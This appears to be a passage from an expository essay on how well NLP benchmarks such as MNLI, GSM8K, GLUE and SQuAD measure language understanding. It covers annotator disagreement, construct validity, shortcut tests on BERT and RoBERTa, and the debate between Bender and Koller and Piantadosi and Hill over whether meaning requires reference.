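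Nie and colleagues had selected doubtful pairs from the MNLI development set. The new majority label differed from the official one for 31.77% of these pairs, or about 5% of the full set. Models trained on SNLI and MNLI were about 90% accurate on the pairs with the most annotator agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least.

Nie and colleagues compare predictions on the least-agreed pairs to random guessing and question whether improving on them is worthwhile. Their own human estimate suggests that there is still something to learn on the disputed pairs as a whole. They collected another 100 labels from different people for 200 of the MNLI pairs:

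| Disputed MNLI pairs | Agreement with the official label | Agreement with the new majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 67% | 64% |
| Majority of 100 other people | 66% | 86% |

RoBERTa-large scores level with a hundred people on the official labels but 22 points below them on the better-supported labels. Much of the uncertainty that looks unavoidable in these pairs comes from having asked only five people.

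Real disagreement can also produce a "superhuman" score. Bowman and Dahl's example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably deny it, but some officials have ruled that a burrito is a sandwich. Suppose everyone agrees on 80% of a test, and on the other 20% each person has a 60% chance of giving the more common answer. Someone who reports their own view then scores

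0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

When five people vote on a disputed item, the majority picks the more common answer 68% of the time, which gives a total score of 0.94. A model that has learned from the training data which answer is usually more common could score 1.00, outscoring people without understanding any sentence better than they do.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Nie and colleagues, therefore propose scoring a model against the full distribution of human answers. Models from 2020 did badly on that measure, and their accuracy on the majority label did not predict how well they did on it. Researchers still use the data for this purpose, as in *SHALA-LLM* (2026). But a single label is adequate for most pairs, so human disagreement matters more when comparing models at 91% and 93% accuracy than at 60% and 90%.

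### Construct validity

GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, scored by the share of final answers that match exactly. Its makers presented it as a way to study reasoning in language models. A model can lose points by misreading the problem or multiplying incorrectly, and gain points by having memorised the answer. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school maths questions, but much less clearly a valid measure of "logical reasoning". They use *construct validity* to mean the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim like these, so the same score can be more valid for one claim than for another.

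One way to check what a benchmark measures is to see whether its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability and diverge from scores on tests of different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. MNLI has poor convergent validity, since BERT does well on it but fails most of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, another test of inference.

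Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a benchmark:

- A good score should imply that the system does the task reliably on text of the same kind. The examples must cover the relevant range of language, and artefacts must be too weak to get a system near the human score.
- The labels should be correct, and the scoring should allow for legitimate disagreement.
- The test should be large and hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
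- The benchmark should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal one that has them.

In 2021 they believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four. The fourth matters for how people use models but not for whether models understand, since, as they point out, a system can comprehend well and still be prejudiced.

The third criterion gets harder to meet as models improve. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes 5% of the errors, as does raising it from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the second improvement takes two orders of magnitude more test data, which seems too high. In the usual formula, the sample needed grows with p(1 − p)/d², where p is the accuracy and d is the difference to detect. This is 0.16/0.01² = 1,600 in the first case and 0.0196/0.001² = 19,600 in the second, about twelve times as much. The factor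 would be 100 only if results varied as much from item to item at 98% accuracy as at 80%.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that better construction can fix a benchmark of *general* language understanding. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. GLUE's makers collected 30 suggestions from colleagues and chose among them largely for practical reasons, such as licences, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. They did not base the choice on a theory of what understanding consists of. Raji and colleagues note that the benchmark lacks pragmatics (what speakers imply without stating it) and a proper test of negation. The scores also combine knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. When Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score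 on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called it a milestone towards general AI.

The criticism is convincing against that kind of claim, but weaker against a modest interpretation of GLUE, because Raji and colleagues accept that the suite can show whether a model generalises across its tasks. Real reading requires world knowledge as well as knowledge of the language, so testing both together isn't a mistake in itself. But a researcher can't tell from a low score which one the model lacks.

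Newer benchmarks have not solved these problems. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, nearly all of them more recent than MNLI and SQuAD.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compare with other benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
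| Compare with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% are for concepts with no agreed definition. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their examples from data that happened to be easily available, and another 27.0% took some of them from such data. These counts are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The counts also cover only what papers report. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, but readers then have little reason to assume so.

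### Whether a model relies on the right words

In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) consider "understanding" a misleading word for what current systems do and replace it with testable conditions. They say a system has human-level competence at a task if it performs the task correctly, relies mainly on information that a competent speaker would also find relevant, and keeps doing so when the data change in ways that wouldn't trouble such a speaker.

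Ray Choudhury and colleagues applied this approach to two skills, comparing values and working out what a pronoun refers to. Take the question "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?" A reader has to recognise that the answer is the film with the smaller release year, find both films in the text, and compare 2003 with 1932. To test the last step, they replaced "earlier" with "later", which reverses the answer. For pronouns, they wrote 100 edits by hand that added a new person to the passage and made the pronoun refer to that person, which changed the answer. The old answer stayed in the text. Contrast sets use similar edits, but in this study every edit had to change the answer.

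| F1 | Pronouns, original | Pronouns, edited | Comparison, original | Comparison, edited | Comparison, edited with unseen words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

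Four of the five models seem to have learned to compare, but their scores drop when the question contains a comparative that never occurred in their training data. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised particular words instead of learning the general idea. That is fair for the smaller models, which score close to the 50 or so expected from picking one of the two films at random. RoBERTa-large scores well above that, so it had learned something more general, though less than a person who knows that "younger" and "more junior" can mean the same.

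They also estimated which words influenced each answer, using two methods. Occlusion hides a word and measures how much the answer's score changes. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the score is to a word as the input changes gradually from blanks to the real text. When RoBERTa-large answered both versions of a comparison question correctly, the relevant words, such as "earlier", had significantly more influence than others in 67.0% of cases by occlusion and 33.8% by integrated gradients. For BERT-small, the figures were 16.3% and 86.3%. The two methods rank the models in opposite orders, so the edited questions are much better evidence than these estimates.

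The same study shows that the existence of a shortcut proves little about how a given model answers questions. Ray Choudhury and colleagues programmed several versions of the sentence-and-type shortcut, and the best had an F1 of 21.5 on the pronoun questions. BERT-small scored 50.9 and RoBERTa-large 82.1, so even the smallest model must have used a better strategy or several shortcuts at once. On questions that the shortcut does solve, a careful reader gives the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which method a model used.

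The results on edited pronouns are stronger evidence against the models, but they are also consistent with partial ability. A model that always picked the most frequent name in the passage could not answer both versions of a question correctly, and RoBERTa-large still scored 70.7 after the edit, with a margin of error of about nine points for a sample of 100. BERT-base may fail because it does not encode which person a pronoun refers to, or because it encodes this but does not use it. People also skim, so human scores on the same edited passages would show how much of the drop should count as evidence against the models.

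### Meaning and text

Even a model that passed all these tests might not convince Bender and Koller (2020), who argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I.

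Meaning can be defined as a set of pairs, each made up of an expression and a communicative intent that someone can use it to convey. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. A system trained only on expressions has no data on which intents go with them.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some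 sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Its earlier replies had worked because A assumed they meant something and supplied the meaning herself.

Bender and Koller's argument has limited direct bearing on GLUE and SQuAD scores because they exempt models trained further on inference or reading comprehension. A label like "entailed" gives information about how two texts are related in meaning, so the training data includes more than form. They think such a model might learn some aspects of meaning, but cite the HANS results as a reason for caution. They also accept that photographs or other links to the world could make meaning learnable, so the argument doesn't cover models trained on both images and text.

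Their prediction about the bear now looks wrong. GPT-2 produced nonsense when they gave it a similar plea for help, but current chat models give sensible advice on such questions. This does not refute their claim about reference, since a system could recommend sharpening a stick without being able to tell a stick from a coconut.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that reference is what gives words their meaning. "Justice" has meaning without referring to an object, and so does "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. Most people would accept a chip inside an envelope as a postage stamp, even if they had never imagined one, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to others,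 as the concept of a stamp relates to payment, letters and delivery. Reference is one part of that role and matters more for some words than for others.

A model can learn relations between concepts from text because its writers had them in mind. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained on text had largely recovered which colours are close to which. They don't claim that models capture every aspect of human meaning, and they list reference, robust reasoning and knowledge of speakers' goals among what is still missing.

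Another reply is that reference matters but does not require each speaker to have contact with the object. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way.

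*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even conceptual role theories, which base meaning on inference, need some connection between words, perception and action. Otherwise a network of concepts could be consistent without being about anything in particular. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

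Benchmark scores could settle part of this dispute, because Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. A text-only model that kept passing harder tests would count against them. But MNLI compares sentences with sentences, so its scores don't measure the link to the world that their definition requires. They suggest a test that would measure it, in which the system has to point to the part of a photograph that a sentence describes. A text-only model's failure on that test wouldn't count against Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that someone who can't recognise a coconut may still know a good deal about what the word means. They consider success on tasks encouraging, but think that only the relations between a model's internal states can show which meanings it has. Because the two sides disagree about whether meaning requires reference,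 they could agree on every score and still reach different conclusions about understanding.
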